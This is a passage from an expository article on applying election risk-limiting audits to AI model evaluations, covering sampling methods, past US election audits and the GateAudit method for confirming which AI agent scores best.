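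Ao and colleagues correct an option's average AI score by adding the average difference between the human label and the AI score, with each difference weighted by the inverse of that item's chance of being checked. Checking stops when the leader's interval lies entirely above every rival's. In simulations with four options, where a human label cost 20 times as much as an AI score, concentrating checks where the AI scores were least reliable cut the total cost by about half compared with checking a fixed 10 percent of items. This saving is larger than the one AAELI achieved compared with giving every item an equal chance of a check, but Ao and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

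### When the random draw stops protecting the result

These methods support the claim that the guarantee comes from the random draw and the AI affects only efficiency, but only under three conditions. First, auditors must know each item's probability of selection. Ao and colleagues advise logging it for every item, since it may change with each new label. If reviewers pick whatever looks suspicious, nobody can calculate the weights, and a sample like the one with 27.5 percent errors can't be used to estimate the true error rate. Second, the bets must allow for the largest possible payoff, as the financial audit showed. Third, the labels must be correct, because a label that repeats the AI judge's mistake counts as agreement, however carefully auditors drew the sample.

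Every item also needs a positive chance of selection, including the easy questions that an AI system has marked as almost certainly right. Suppose the judge is right on all 2,000 hard questions but wrongly gave 700 of the 8,000 easy ones to A. By expert labels, B won by 5,100 to 4,900. If experts checked only hard questions, they would find no errors, even if they checked all 2,000. An audit that treated those questions as representative would always confirm A, so its true risk would be 100 percent, whatever risk limit the auditors had announced.

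Choi and colleagues give a formula for what one can infer from such labels alone. If A won 56 percent of the hard questions, A's share of the whole list could be anywhere from 11 to 91 percent, because nothing is known about the other 8,000 questions. Auditors can say more about unchecked items because they randomly select which items to check.

Including the easy questions solves the problem. If 40 percent of the draws go to them, as in the earlier example, the chance that 149 draws miss all 700 errors is about 0.5 percent. Giving easy questions a very small chance of selection is still valid, but it requires many more draws. If only 1 percent of the draws go to easy questions, each of those draws counts 80 times as much as it would under equal sampling, and even a sample without errors must contain about 4,000 draws, compared with 49 if every question had the same chance of selection.

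### Auditors who choose cases as they go

People who test AI systems often choose cases without fixed probabilities. They try a few, notice a weakness and look for more cases like it. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) worked out what an auditor can conclude from this kind of testing.

Their method tests the claim that a system meets a performance threshold in every group of cases above a certain size, such as 5 percent of all cases. The auditor chooses a group, draws a case from it at random, checks the result and chooses the next group based on the results so far. With a threshold of 83 percent, the auditor might bet that accuracy is only 73 percent. An error multiplies the stake by 0.27/0.17, or 1.59, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.73/0.83, or 0.88. If the claim is true, no choice of groups makes these bets favorable,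 so a stake that reaches 20 times its starting value is evidence of a failing group, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on an AI system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across the 28 categories. Their automated auditor started without information about which categories were weak, but learned to concentrate on them. An auditor who went straight to the worst category would need about 25 labels on average for the bets above to reach 20.

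A pass is harder to interpret. The auditor sets a budget of cases for finding a failing group. Once the budget is used up, the auditor bets a second stake that the groups they keep choosing meet the threshold, and the system passes if this stake reaches 20. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance at awarding a pass before the budget runs out.

A pass means only that this auditor did not find a failing group with the strategy they used. In simulations of a system with a planted weakness in chemistry questions, auditors who followed fixed sampling plans often passed it. Concluding that no failing group exists also requires assuming that the auditor would eventually find any such group with that strategy.

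This kind of audit can't estimate average performance, because the auditor looks for difficult cases. It therefore can't confirm that model A beat model B on a list of questions. It can refute a claim about every group, such as a company's claim that its model passes 90 percent of the tests in each of four languages. To do so, the auditor must draw cases at random within the chosen language. Ten hand-picked wrong answers in Spanish show that the model makes mistakes in Spanish, but not that it fails more than 10 percent of the Spanish tests.

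## When the sample does not confirm the outcome

A sample may fail to confirm a reported outcome because the outcome is wrong, but it may also fail to confirm a correct one if the margin is narrow or the draw was unlucky. Auditors often cannot tell which has happened, so they escalate, if necessary to a full review. Without a full review, an audit could raise doubts about a wrong outcome but not correct it.

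In *Stylish Risk-Limiting Audits in Practice*, Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2023) describe the procedure their software follows. Auditors choose a sample size, read the ballots and calculate how strong the evidence is for each assertion. They drop every contest that has met its risk limit, estimate how many more ballots the others need, and draw more. At any point they may stop sampling and count all the ballots in a contest, perhaps because the announced winner seems to have lost or because a full count looks like less work.

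Switching to a full count early is always safe, because a full count cannot confirm a wrong winner. But *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) points out that overturning an outcome on statistical grounds alone could replace a right outcome with a wrong one. For example, if 250 of the first 400 expert labels favor model B, A has almost certainly lost, but declaring B the winner without a full count would still carry a small risk of error.

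### Audits that stop after a fixed share

In 2009, most US audit laws required officials to count a set percentage of precincts or machines and then stop. According to Hall and colleagues, most had no provision for expanding the audit even if it revealed large errors.

In the running example, if 900 of the judge's 1,000 errors favored A, then B really won by 5,200 to 4,800. A 1 percent check covers 100 questions and will find about ten errors, nine of them in A's favor. If the rules end the audit there, the company can correct those ten verdicts and still announce that A won, by 5,592 to 4,408.

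Some states expanded their audits when they found enough errors. Alaska required a full count if the hand count differed from the reported results by 1 percent. Tennessee added another 3 percent of precincts, and officials could then count as many more as they considered appropriate. Minnesota had three stages, ending in a full recount. Hall and colleagues objected that Minnesota's thresholds ignored chance variation between samples and did not change with the margin. Fixed thresholds would work badly for AI judges too. A 1 percent threshold would send almost every evaluation to full expert review, while a 15 percent threshold would usually let the wrong outcome in the example stand.

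The older rules designed to find at least one error would limit the risk if any error led to a full count. But if an AI judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, 99.5 percent of audits that sample 50 items will find an error and end in full review.

### California's first risk-limiting audits

In 2008, Hall and colleagues ran four audits in three California counties, which they believe were the first risk-limiting audits anywhere. The risk limit was 25 percent, so a wrong outcome would have led to a full hand count at least 75 percent of the time. The samples were large because the teams counted whole batches of ballots.

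| Contest | Reported margin | Ballots cast | Ballots checked | Differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin County, Measure A | 5.1% | 6,157 | 4,336 | At most 4 votes in a batch |
| Yolo County, Measure W | 51.4% | 36,418 | 2,585 | One vote in each direction |
| Marin County, Measure B | 19.1% | 121,295 | 3,347 | None |
| Santa Cruz County, supervisor | 9.6% | 26,655 | 7,105 | Up to 8 votes in a batch |

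All four audits confirmed the reported outcome without a full count. Measure A, a school tax that needed a two-thirds majority, required the largest share of ballots because only nine precincts voted and a single batch could have held enough errors to change the result. The team drew six of the eight batches from polling places and six of the eight main batches of mail ballots. If exactly one batch had been bad, the draw would have had a 2/8 chance of missing it, which is the 25 percent limit. Under California's ordinary 1 percent rule, which requires at least one precinct per contest, the audit would have covered one of the nine precincts and had an 8/9 chance of missing a single bad one.

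In Santa Cruz, the hand counters included provisional ballots that the reported totals had left out. The team knew this probably explained most of the differences but still treated all of them as errors, and the audit confirmed the outcome. Treating every discrepancy as an error is a sensible rule for AI evaluations too, because auditors who are allowed to dismiss discrepancies they can explain will probably find explanations for many of them.

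### Colorado's regular audits

Colorado has audited every statewide election since November 2017, but its first audits did not limit the risk for statewide contests. In *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)*, Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018) explain that a margin and a risk limit apply to a whole contest, so a county cannot audit its own part of a governor's race separately. They report that by 2018 Colorado had carried out only "RLA-like procedures" on county portions of such contests. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) called for improving the state's software so that officials could audit contests that cross county lines.

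Later audits included statewide contests and one contest in each participating county. They usually take a few days. According to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2024), the 2024 audit ran from November 18 to 21, and no audit since 2017 had found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction. The 2025 audit ran from November 17 to 19 (Colorado Department of State, *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete*, 2025).

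The audits do find discrepancies. The Colorado Department of State's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* draws on results from a third round, so at least part of that audit apparently went beyond its first sample. Officials attributed the discrepancies to causes such as unclear voter marks, auditors entering the wrong choice or pulling the wrong ballot, and a narrow limitation of the voting system. They described these explanations as their own interpretation, so the explanations are weak evidence about how well the machines work. The risk limit does not depend on them, provided that the discrepancies stay in the calculation.

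### Georgia's count of five million ballots

In 2020, Georgia planned to audit a sample of ballots with a 10 percent risk limit. But Joe Biden led Donald Trump by only 0.3 percent, so the state would have had to sample about 1.5 million ballots, according to the Carter Center's *The Georgia Risk-Limiting Audit/Hand Tally* (2021). Finding that many individual ballots in storage would have taken more work than counting all of them. With nine days left before certification, officials announced a full hand count on November 11.

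Workers in all 159 counties counted about 5 million ballots. *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), by VotingWorks, the nonprofit that supplied the audit software, gives Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857, a lead of 12,284. The vote total differed from the machine count by about 0.1 percent, and the margin by about 0.01 percent.

The Carter Center, which monitored the count in 25 counties, described it as an audit with a risk limit of zero and concluded that it confirmed the result. That description is correct only if the hand count was complete and accurate. Stark (2024) argues in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity* that it was neither. Fulton County, which includes Atlanta, produced 1,927 tally sheets, but the official spreadsheet had 1,916 rows for it. Stark identified 11 sheets, with more than 3,900 votes, that were missing from the audit's totals.

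Including those sheets would have widened Biden's lead by 706 votes. Stark finds no evidence that the reported outcome was wrong, but argues that the audit provided no evidence that it was right either. Fulton's two machine counts differed by 851 ballot records and included some ballots two or three times. The state had no trustworthy inventory to check any of the counts against.

The Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 General Election Risk Limiting Audit* attributes the differences to human error in hand counting. It puts the highest error rate in any Georgia county at 0.73 percent and cites a study that found rates of up to 2 percent. Stark calculates that Fulton's discrepancy would be 0.87 percent with the missing sheets included. That is still below 2 percent, but counting errors cannot explain why completed sheets were missing. Comparing the number of sheets with the number of rows would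 have revealed the problem. After a full expert review of AI verdicts, auditors should likewise check that every item has exactly one final label.

Georgia's later audits used samples. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024), officials checked 442 batches in the 2024 presidential race at a 5 percent risk limit, and 381 matched the machine count exactly. In November 2026, the state audited a record 20 contests, including all statewide and congressional races. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that workers counted more than a million ballots by hand.

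Before that expansion, Glazer and colleagues criticized how few contests states audited. Georgia law required an audit of one contest every two years, and Colorado law required audits of two per election, yet officials cited the results as proof that the whole system worked. An audit of one contest provides no evidence about who won another. Similarly, a company that audits one comparison between models cannot use the result to vouch for the same judge's other comparisons.

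### Withholding the verdict or claiming less

Georgia could switch to a full count within days because almost anyone can learn to read a ballot. Officials produced the training video overnight, and counties recruited poll workers as counters. AI evaluations rarely have so many qualified reviewers available. At five minutes each, 10,000 expert labels take more than 830 hours, and some items may be too difficult for any unaided expert. Companies therefore need a substitute for full review. The election proofs show what some substitutes can guarantee, although this argument rests on theory rather than trials with AI evaluations.

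The simplest substitute is to withhold the verdict. A company sets a budget of, say, 416 labels and reports "not confirmed" if the stake has not reached 20 by then. The chance of confirming a wrong outcome is still at most 5 percent, because stopping early only removes opportunities for the stake to reach 20. But the audit no longer corrects wrong outcomes, and it leaves many right ones unconfirmed. If A really won by a 12 percent margin, confirming the win would take about 416 labels on average, but more than a third of audits would need more than that and run out of budget.

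Withholding confirmation protects the company only if it then acts cautiously. It can usually do so by keeping its present model, whereas an election has to put someone in office. If the company deploys model A whether or not the audit confirms the result, the risk limit has no effect on the decision.

The company can also make a weaker claim, though this neither confirms nor corrects the original claim that A won. Suppose that when the budget runs out, the lower end of the confidence sequence for A's share is 48 percent. The company can then report that A trails B by less than 4 percentage points, if it trails at all. This may be enough if A is much cheaper. The 5 percent guarantee still applies, even though nobody chose the figure in advance, because a confidence sequence covers every threshold at once.

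This freedom does not cover searching for a topic on which A did well. If the models are tied on each of ten topics and auditors test each one separately at 5 percent, the chance of wrongly confirming at least one win for A can reach 40 percent. To keep that chance at or below 5 percent, auditors would have to list the topics beforehand and test each at 0.5 percent.

The auditors can also report how strong the evidence became. Stark shows that one divided by the stake is a valid *P-value* at any point in the audit. If the outcome is wrong, the chance that this value ever falls to 8 percent or lower is at most 8 percent. If the stake peaked at 12.5, the auditors can report 8 percent, and a reader who had already decided to accept 10 percent can rely on the result. A company that wanted 5 percent but settles for 8 after seeing the data no longer has a risk limit, because it might have settled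 for 15 if the evidence had been weaker.

### Trying a better judge

A company might replace the AI judge and run all 10,000 questions again, but this produces a new reported outcome without checking the old one. Hall and colleagues raised a similar concern about a 2009 Colorado law that defined a wrong outcome as one inconsistent with a "full recount". Officials could have read that term as allowing another machine count, so Hall and colleagues wanted the law to specify a hand count.

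The new outcome needs its own audit, which may be much shorter. At a 2 percent margin, a comparison audit takes about 6,000 checks if the judge reverses 10 percent of the items, and about 300 if it makes no errors. If the new judge picks B and the audit confirms this, the company has corrected a wrong outcome without a full review. However, a better judge may still pick the wrong model, and the company may not find a better judge.

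In a polling audit, auditors can reuse the old labels and continue with the same stake if the new judge also picks A. In a comparison audit, they should draw a fresh sample, because developers may have tuned the new judge on the questions already labeled. Even with a fresh sample, the 5 percent limit applies to each audit separately, and the company has now had two chances to confirm a wrong outcome.

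### Asking senior experts about disputed items

If senior experts review only the cases where an expert disagrees with the AI judge, the audit can lose both parts of its guarantee.

Suppose the senior experts' judgment is the standard, and by that standard the judge wrongly gave 900 questions to A and 100 to B. The correct result is therefore a win for B by 5,200 to 4,800. The ordinary experts share some of the judge's bias toward long answers and would agree with it on 400 of the 900 questions wrongly given to A. They would dispute the other 500 and the 100 wrongly given to B. The senior experts would settle every dispute correctly, but they would never see the 400 errors on which the ordinary experts and the judge agreed.

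The audit can therefore detect a net error of only 400 in A's favor, but it would take 600 to change the winner. If the audit continues long enough, it will almost always confirm A, whatever the risk limit. A full review under the same rule would also fail, because it would find that A won 5,200 to 4,800.

The guarantee still holds if seniors label every sampled item, or if they also review a random share of the undisputed ones. If they see one undisputed item in ten, each error they find there must count ten times, so the auditors must make smaller bets and collect more labels. Alternatively, two experts could label each sampled item independently, with a third deciding when they differ. The AI verdict then doesn't affect which items get a second look, and the guarantee holds relative to the labels this panel would give.

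Some Georgia counties made a similar mistake in 2024. The Carter Center's *Georgia 2024 General Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025) reports that officials in Fulton and Paulding counties required hand tallies to match the machine tallies exactly, although the audit rules did not. In Fulton, workers had to recount very large batches several times. If workers recount only when the tallies differ, hand-count errors that happen to match the machine tally are more likely to go uncorrected.

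### Auditing until something passes

When an election audit does not confirm the outcome, a full count settles it, but a developer whose AI audit ends with a withheld verdict can revise the model and ask for another audit. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model beats the current one, but each revised version is in fact only tied with it. Every audit has up to a 5 percent chance of wrongly confirming a win. With 20 independent audits, the chance that at least one does so can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Anyone who sees only the successful audit will think the risk was 5 percent. A set of assertions about one outcome needs no correction for multiple testing because all of them must pass, but repeated audits do because the developer needs only one to succeed.

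A wrong confirmation is most likely when the versions' true shares are close to the threshold. Suppose the auditors set their bets for a true share of 56 percent, as in the running example. If every version's true share is 48 percent, the chance of a wrong confirmation in 20 audits is at most about 13 percent. If every version's true share is 45 percent, the chance is below 1 percent.

One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the planned attempts. This keeps the total risk within 5 percent, even if the audits are not independent. It also raises the threshold for the stake and requires more expert labels, as shown here for polling audits with a 12 percent margin and a very large list.

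| Planned attempts | Total risk at 5% each | Limit per attempt for 5% in total | Stake required | Average labels to confirm a true win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 20 | 416 |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 100 | 640 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 400 | 832 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.05% | 2,000 | 1,056 |

Planning for 20 attempts doubles the number of labels an audit needs. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, auditors can give attempt k a risk limit of 5 percent divided by k(k + 1). The limits are 2.5 percent, 0.83 percent, 0.42 percent and so on, and they never add up to more than 5 percent. The tenth attempt would need about 1,070 labels.

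Dividing the risk limit is not enough if the developer can see which sampled questions the model lost. Suppose the model wins 4,500 of 10,000 questions, including 180 of the 400 in the sample. The developer then improves the model's answers to 100 of the sampled questions it lost. The model now appears to win clearly, with 280 of the 400, but it wins only 4,600 of the 10,000. So auditors must freeze each new version before drawing a fresh sample for it. Experts also have to judge the new answers, so labels from earlier attempts save little work.

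Someone also has to count the audit attempts, because a developer could abandon audits that are going badly, or hire several auditors and publish only the favorable report. To prevent this, the organizers can require developers to register every attempt before drawing the sample and to publish all the results.

Organizations that audit hundreds of outcomes might prefer to limit the long-run share of confirmed outcomes that are wrong. Hall and colleagues call this share the "false electoral rate" and expect that controlling it could greatly reduce hand counting, though the calculations would be at least as complex. This approach may suit a company that makes many routine comparisons and can tolerate a few mistakes. It is less suitable for a single high-stakes decision, because a low average error rate does not limit the risk that a particular outcome is wrong.

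## A risk-limiting audit of which AI agent scored best

AI agents are systems that work through a task in many steps. Developers often choose between them by running them all on the same tasks and counting successes, which can be expensive. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost about $40,000.

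*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026), a preprint dated December 1, 2026, applies election-audit statistics directly to this problem. It considers a table with a row for each task and a column for each agent, where each cell shows whether the agent would pass the task in a full run. The true winner is the agent with the most passes in the complete table, with ties broken by an order fixed in advance. The auditor starts with a provisional table that takes few resources to produce and can request a full run of any cell. The auditor must identify the true winner with probability at least 1 − α, using as few full runs as possible. This is in effect a comparison audit with full runs in place of expert labels.

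### One bet against each rival

Suppose that in a provisional table of 500 tasks, agent A passes 300 and agent B passes 280, and A would win a tie. B is the better agent only if full runs would shift the difference by at least 21 tasks in B's favor. Such a shift could come from errors in A's 300 passes and B's 220 failures. GateAudit's bets against B use only these 520 cells, because correcting the other 480 can only help A.

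If B really won, at least 21 of the 520 relevant cells are wrong, so a randomly drawn cell is right with probability at most 499/520. GateAudit bets that the cell is right, at odds that would be fair if the probability were exactly 499/520. If it risked half the stake, a right cell would multiply the stake by 1.021 and a wrong one would halve it. Like SqKelly, GateAudit instead divides the stake among several bet sizes, here four ranging from 25 to 85 percent. At a 5 percent risk limit, just under 100 right cells in a row would rule out B as the winner.

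The chance of drawing a cell is proportional to the largest error it could contain. If every task counts equally, all the relevant cells have the same chance. If one task counts three times as much as the others, its cells are three times as likely to be drawn.

GateAudit keeps a separate stake for each rival and confirms A when it has ruled out every rival. If the full runs show that A has lost, or if the relevant cells run out, GateAudit completes the cells of the agents still in contention until it knows the exact winner.

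With 40 agents there are 39 bets, but each stake still has to reach only 20. The extra bets need no correction, just as extra assertions about an election need none. GateAudit can announce the wrong agent only if it rules out the true winner, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

### Runs that stop early

The provisional table described so far could be wrong in either direction. On close contests from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, Panda found that an ordinary comparison audit had to run 84 to 99 percent of the cells. GateAudit saves most of its runs by building the provisional table so that errors can occur in only one direction.

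One way is to stop every agent after a fixed number of steps, such as 40. If an agent finishes a task within the limit, the result is final because a full run would be identical. If it reaches the limit without finishing, the table records a failure, which a full run might turn into a pass. A's provisional score therefore cannot be too high, and B can catch up only through its own unfinished runs. If B has 60 of these, the number of relevant cells falls from 520 to 60. If B has 20 or fewer, it cannot make up the 21 tasks, and GateAudit rules it out without any full runs.

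The other way suits programs that must pass a set of tests. The auditor first runs only some of the tests. A program that fails any of them also fails the full set, but a program that passes them all may still fail one of the rest. In this case GateAudit has to check only the provisional leader's passes.

Panda calls these one-sided bounds "causal envelopes". They hold only if the full run exactly repeats the shortened one. If GateAudit runs a cell in full and the result violates a bound, it discards all the bounds and switches to a method that doesn't need them. But it never runs the cells that the bounds have settled, so it cannot detect a violation there.

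### Starting afresh when the leader looks wrong

If the provisional leader did not really win, the stake against the true winner keeps shrinking, and the audit may run almost every cell that could matter. GateAudit therefore pauses the bet against a rival if the stake falls to a quarter of its starting value after at least four relevant draws, but keeps that rival in contention.

If any rivals remain after the first phase, a second phase begins without a presumed winner. GateAudit shuffles the remaining cells of each surviving agent and keeps a confidence sequence for each agent's score. It stops when the lower end of one agent's range is above the upper end of every other agent's range, allowing for ties.

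This phase does need a correction for the number of agents. Since GateAudit has not named a winner in advance, any survivor whose range is too high could take first place from the true winner. As in repeated audits, these risks add up, so GateAudit divides the second phase's risk equally among the survivors.

The two phases must also share the risk limit because, as Ottoboni and colleagues warn, switching methods gives auditors another chance to confirm a wrong outcome. By default, GateAudit allows a 4 percent risk of eliminating the true winner in the first phase and a 1 percent risk of error in the second. The first phase's stakes must reach 25 instead of 20, which takes about 7 percent more draws if every cell is correct. With five survivors, each confidence sequence in the second phase has an error limit of 0.2 percent.

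### Results on recorded runs

Panda tested GateAudit on 40 published SWE-bench Verified runs of the program mini-swe-agent with various AI models. These runs were already complete, so Panda replayed the logs, cut them off at step 40 to make the provisional table, and counted how many cells the audit would have run in full. The next table shows the averages for the highest-scoring agents at a 5 percent risk limit. The last two columns are for a rival method that keeps a confidence sequence for every agent from the start.

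| Agents | All cells | Bounds alone | GateAudit | Confidence sequences with bounds | Confidence sequences without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 925 | 923 | 921 | 1,945 |
| 12 | 6,000 | 2,659 | 2,316 | 2,252 | 4,582 |
| 40 | 20,000 | 4,803 | 3,315 | 3,285 | 9,090 |

GateAudit ran 46 percent of the cells with 4 agents and 17 percent with 40, and never named the wrong winner. Most of the saving came from the bounds alone, which means running the unsettled cells one after another until simple arithmetic decides the winner, with no statistics. With 4 agents, GateAudit's statistical betting saved only two more runs. That contest was very close, with the two best agents solving 384 and 379 of the 500 tasks. With 40 agents, the betting cut the remaining work by almost a third.

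The rival method, which uses confidence sequences, did slightly better than GateAudit in every row when it had the same bounds. It also used 0.3 to 4.2 percent fewer runs across all 11 combinations of top-scoring or randomly chosen agents. The provisional leader was usually wrong in these contests, so GateAudit gained little from its correction-free first phase. Panda also used the final results to build a list of 30 agents for which the provisional leader was right. On that list, the first phase alone needed 2,158 runs, GateAudit 2,348 and confidence sequences 2,564. An auditor cannot know in advance which situation applies, and GateAudit is a compromise between confidence sequences and the first phase alone. It used at most 8.8 percent more runs than the better of those two, while the largest gap was 18.8 percent for confidence sequences and 31.1 percent for the first phase alone.

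GateAudit compared better with PULSE, the method of Tolochinsky and colleagues. PULSE predicts the missing cells from patterns in the table, such as two agents that tend to pass the same tasks, and uses random full runs to correct the predictions. In its own experiments, it needed up to 46 percent fewer runs than an older method called UCB-E to find the best model 95 percent of the time. PULSE works with a fixed budget, so Panda added a stopping rule and gave it the same bounds. The comparison also included EvalPlus, a pair of programming benchmarks with 164 tasks (HumanEval+) and 378 tasks (MBPP+). For 12 agents, the methods ran these shares of the cells:

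| Benchmark | Bounds alone | GateAudit | Confidence sequences with bounds | PULSE with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.3% | 38.3% | 37.4% | 51.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 32.5% | 13.4% | 13.9% | 48.3% |
| MBPP+ | 52.7% | 20.4% | 20.7% | 62.1% |

The statistics helped much more on EvalPlus, where they more than halved the work that remained after the bounds were applied. On SWE-bench with only four agents, PULSE ran slightly fewer cells than GateAudit (45.5 percent versus 46.1 percent) but picked the wrong winner in 1 percent of trials.

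GateAudit's highest observed error rate on these benchmarks was 0.5 percent, or one wrong winner in 200 audits. Sequential Halving and UCB-E, two fixed-budget methods with no guaranteed error limit, were wrong in 54.5 and 47.5 percent of trials, respectively, on MBPP+ with 12 agents, although they could use as many runs as GateAudit. Panda also simulated a harder case, in which eight agents attempted 120 tasks and the winner led the runner-up by a single cell. GateAudit was wrong in 1.8 percent of 500 audits and its first phase alone in 3.2 percent, both within the 5 percent limit.

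### The price of the provisional table

Counting full runs leaves out the cost of the provisional table. For 40 agents on SWE-bench, Panda put the cost of running everything at $7,611. GateAudit would cost $6,274, including the first 40 steps of every run. Confidence sequences without a provisional table would cost $4,060, even though they need almost three times as many full runs. By these figures, the first 40 steps account for about 80 percent of the total cost, so GateAudit can save little. Stopping the agents after 10 steps would reduce GateAudit's cost to $4,905, which is still more than the cost of confidence sequences alone.

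GateAudit is more useful when the partial runs already exist, because it would then avoid 89 percent of the remaining testing. It also works well when provisional results are easy to obtain. On EvalPlus with 12 agents, it reduced total testing time by 73 percent.

### Live runs and changing hardware

Panda also ran five live evaluations on 18 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing code. Most of the evaluations compared four versions of one agent, and the provisional table used the first eight steps of each run. On an Nvidia H100 chip, 58 of the 72 runs finished within eight steps, and GateAudit continued 12 of the other 14. This took 22 percent less time than finishing every run.

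The time savings are uncertain because Panda ran each setup once, always with the full evaluation first. In one setup every agent finished within eight steps, so GateAudit could not have saved any time, yet the second evaluation was 10 percent faster. Subtracting this effect leaves savings of 21 to 24 percent for two of the three evaluations on Nvidia A100 chips and a small loss for the evaluation on a newer Blackwell chip.

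These evaluations hardly tested the election statistics. No bet in the A100 runs reached its threshold, so all the savings there came from the bounds and from continuing runs instead of restarting them. Tie-breaks decided four of the five winners. In two evaluations, every agent failed all 18 tasks.

The winner also depended on the hardware. On the H100, the four versions passed 6, 5, 7 and 6 tasks, so the third version won. On the Blackwell chip, they passed 7, 7, 4 and 6 of the same tasks, so the first version won on a tie-break and the third came last. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. AI models calculate with rounded numbers, and different chips may add them in different orders, which gives slightly different sums. A tiny difference can change one word early in an answer and then everything that follows. Across 12 hardware setups,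 one small reasoning model's accuracy on a math exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, even though the model always chose its most probable next word. Calculating with more digits almost eliminated the variation.

A GateAudit result therefore applies only to one table of runs on one hardware and software setup. If agents behave randomly, the winner of that table may not be the best agent on average. In a simulation with four agents and 120 tasks, even a complete table picked the wrong agent 3.3 percent of the time. With three runs per cell, the error rate fell to 0.3 percent. GateAudit agreed with the complete table in all 300 trials, but it could not correct errors caused by randomness in the table itself. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) accounts for this randomness by running every model on the whole benchmark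 repeatedly and limiting the chance of ever confirming a false ranking between two models. That method doesn't save runs by skipping cells.

### When the bounds are false

Hardware can also invalidate the bounds. In one A100 evaluation, 1 of 107 finished runs gave a different result when Panda ran it again on the same chip. The SWE-bench experiments could not reveal this problem, because a log cut off at step 40 always matches the beginning of the full log.

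Panda therefore changed some of the true results in the SWE-bench contest with four agents. The bounds had settled 1,043 of the 2,000 cells. When 2 percent of these, or about 21 cells, were wrong, GateAudit named the wrong winner in 31.5 percent of audits. This small number of errors mattered because the best agent led by only five tasks. The audit could never select the settled cells, just as experts never checked the easy questions in the earlier example.

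The remedy is to run a random sample of the settled cells first and discard all the bounds if any of them is wrong. The next table shows how often the audit then produced the wrong winner, and how many full runs it needed when nothing was wrong.

| Spot-checks | Wrong winner, 1% violations | Wrong winner, 2% violations | Full runs, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 31.5% | 924 |
| 50 | 4.5% | 8.0% | 972 |
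| 100 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 1,022 |
| 150 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1,072 |

With 2 percent violations, 150 spot-checks found a wrong cell in 94 percent of audits, and none of the 200 audits named the wrong winner. But the average number of full runs rose from 924 to 1,903 out of 2,000, because an audit without the bounds needs nearly all of them.

A spot-check that finds no errors does not restore the 5 percent guarantee either. If all 150 cells are right, the auditor can be 99 percent confident that fewer than 30 settled cells are wrong, but far fewer errors could overturn a lead of five tasks. Panda's strict solution is to allow for 29 wrong results in either direction in every agent's score. This keeps the guarantee, with a slightly higher risk limit, but in a close contest the audit would have to run almost all the cells.

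### If an expert decided what counts as a pass

GateAudit treats the result of a full program run as the truth. On SWE-bench, an agent passes a task if its code passes the project's tests. Those tests have known problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models may have seen its tasks during training, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as flawed. If an agent led because of these flaws, an audit would still confirm it as the winner.

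Experts also disagree with the test results. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models, so switching from tests to expert judgment could change which agent scores best.

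An expert reference would also remove most of GateAudit's savings. A finished run would no longer settle its cell, because an expert might reject code that passes every test. The auditor could check only the passes by assuming that experts reject all code that fails the tests, but METR found one exception to this among 27 issues, or 3.7 percent. One case is too few for a reliable rate, but 2 percent was enough to produce wrong winners in almost a third of Panda's audits. Without bounds, the auditor would need an ordinary comparison audit, which had to check at least 84 percent of the cells in close SWE-bench contests. If an expert took 15 minutes per cell, reviewing all 20,000 would take 5,000 hours.

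Expert review needs far fewer labels when one label can grade every agent. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI setups that read 385 messages from bank customers and identified what each customer wanted. A person's label for a message shows which of the four answers are right. All four setups gave the same answer on 338 messages, so labeling those could not affect the comparison. Finding a setup within one percentage point of the best took about 28 labels when the researchers sampled only the other 47 messages, compared with 222 when they sampled from all 385.

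Sharing labels in this way works only when each task has a single correct answer. Two agents can fix the same software bug with different code, so an expert has to review each version. Ao and colleagues also developed a method for such cases and tried it in 1,000 simulated comparisons of four setups. Its confidence ranges were correct every time, but none of the comparisons had produced a winner after 2,000 rounds.

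## What takes the place of the paper ballot

An election audit relies on a full hand count to correct a wrong outcome, so its guarantee is only as good as the paper ballots. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines a wrong outcome as one that differs from what a perfectly accurate hand count of the paper would show. If someone has swapped or removed ballots, even a perfect count may show the wrong winner, and the audit will confirm that winner.

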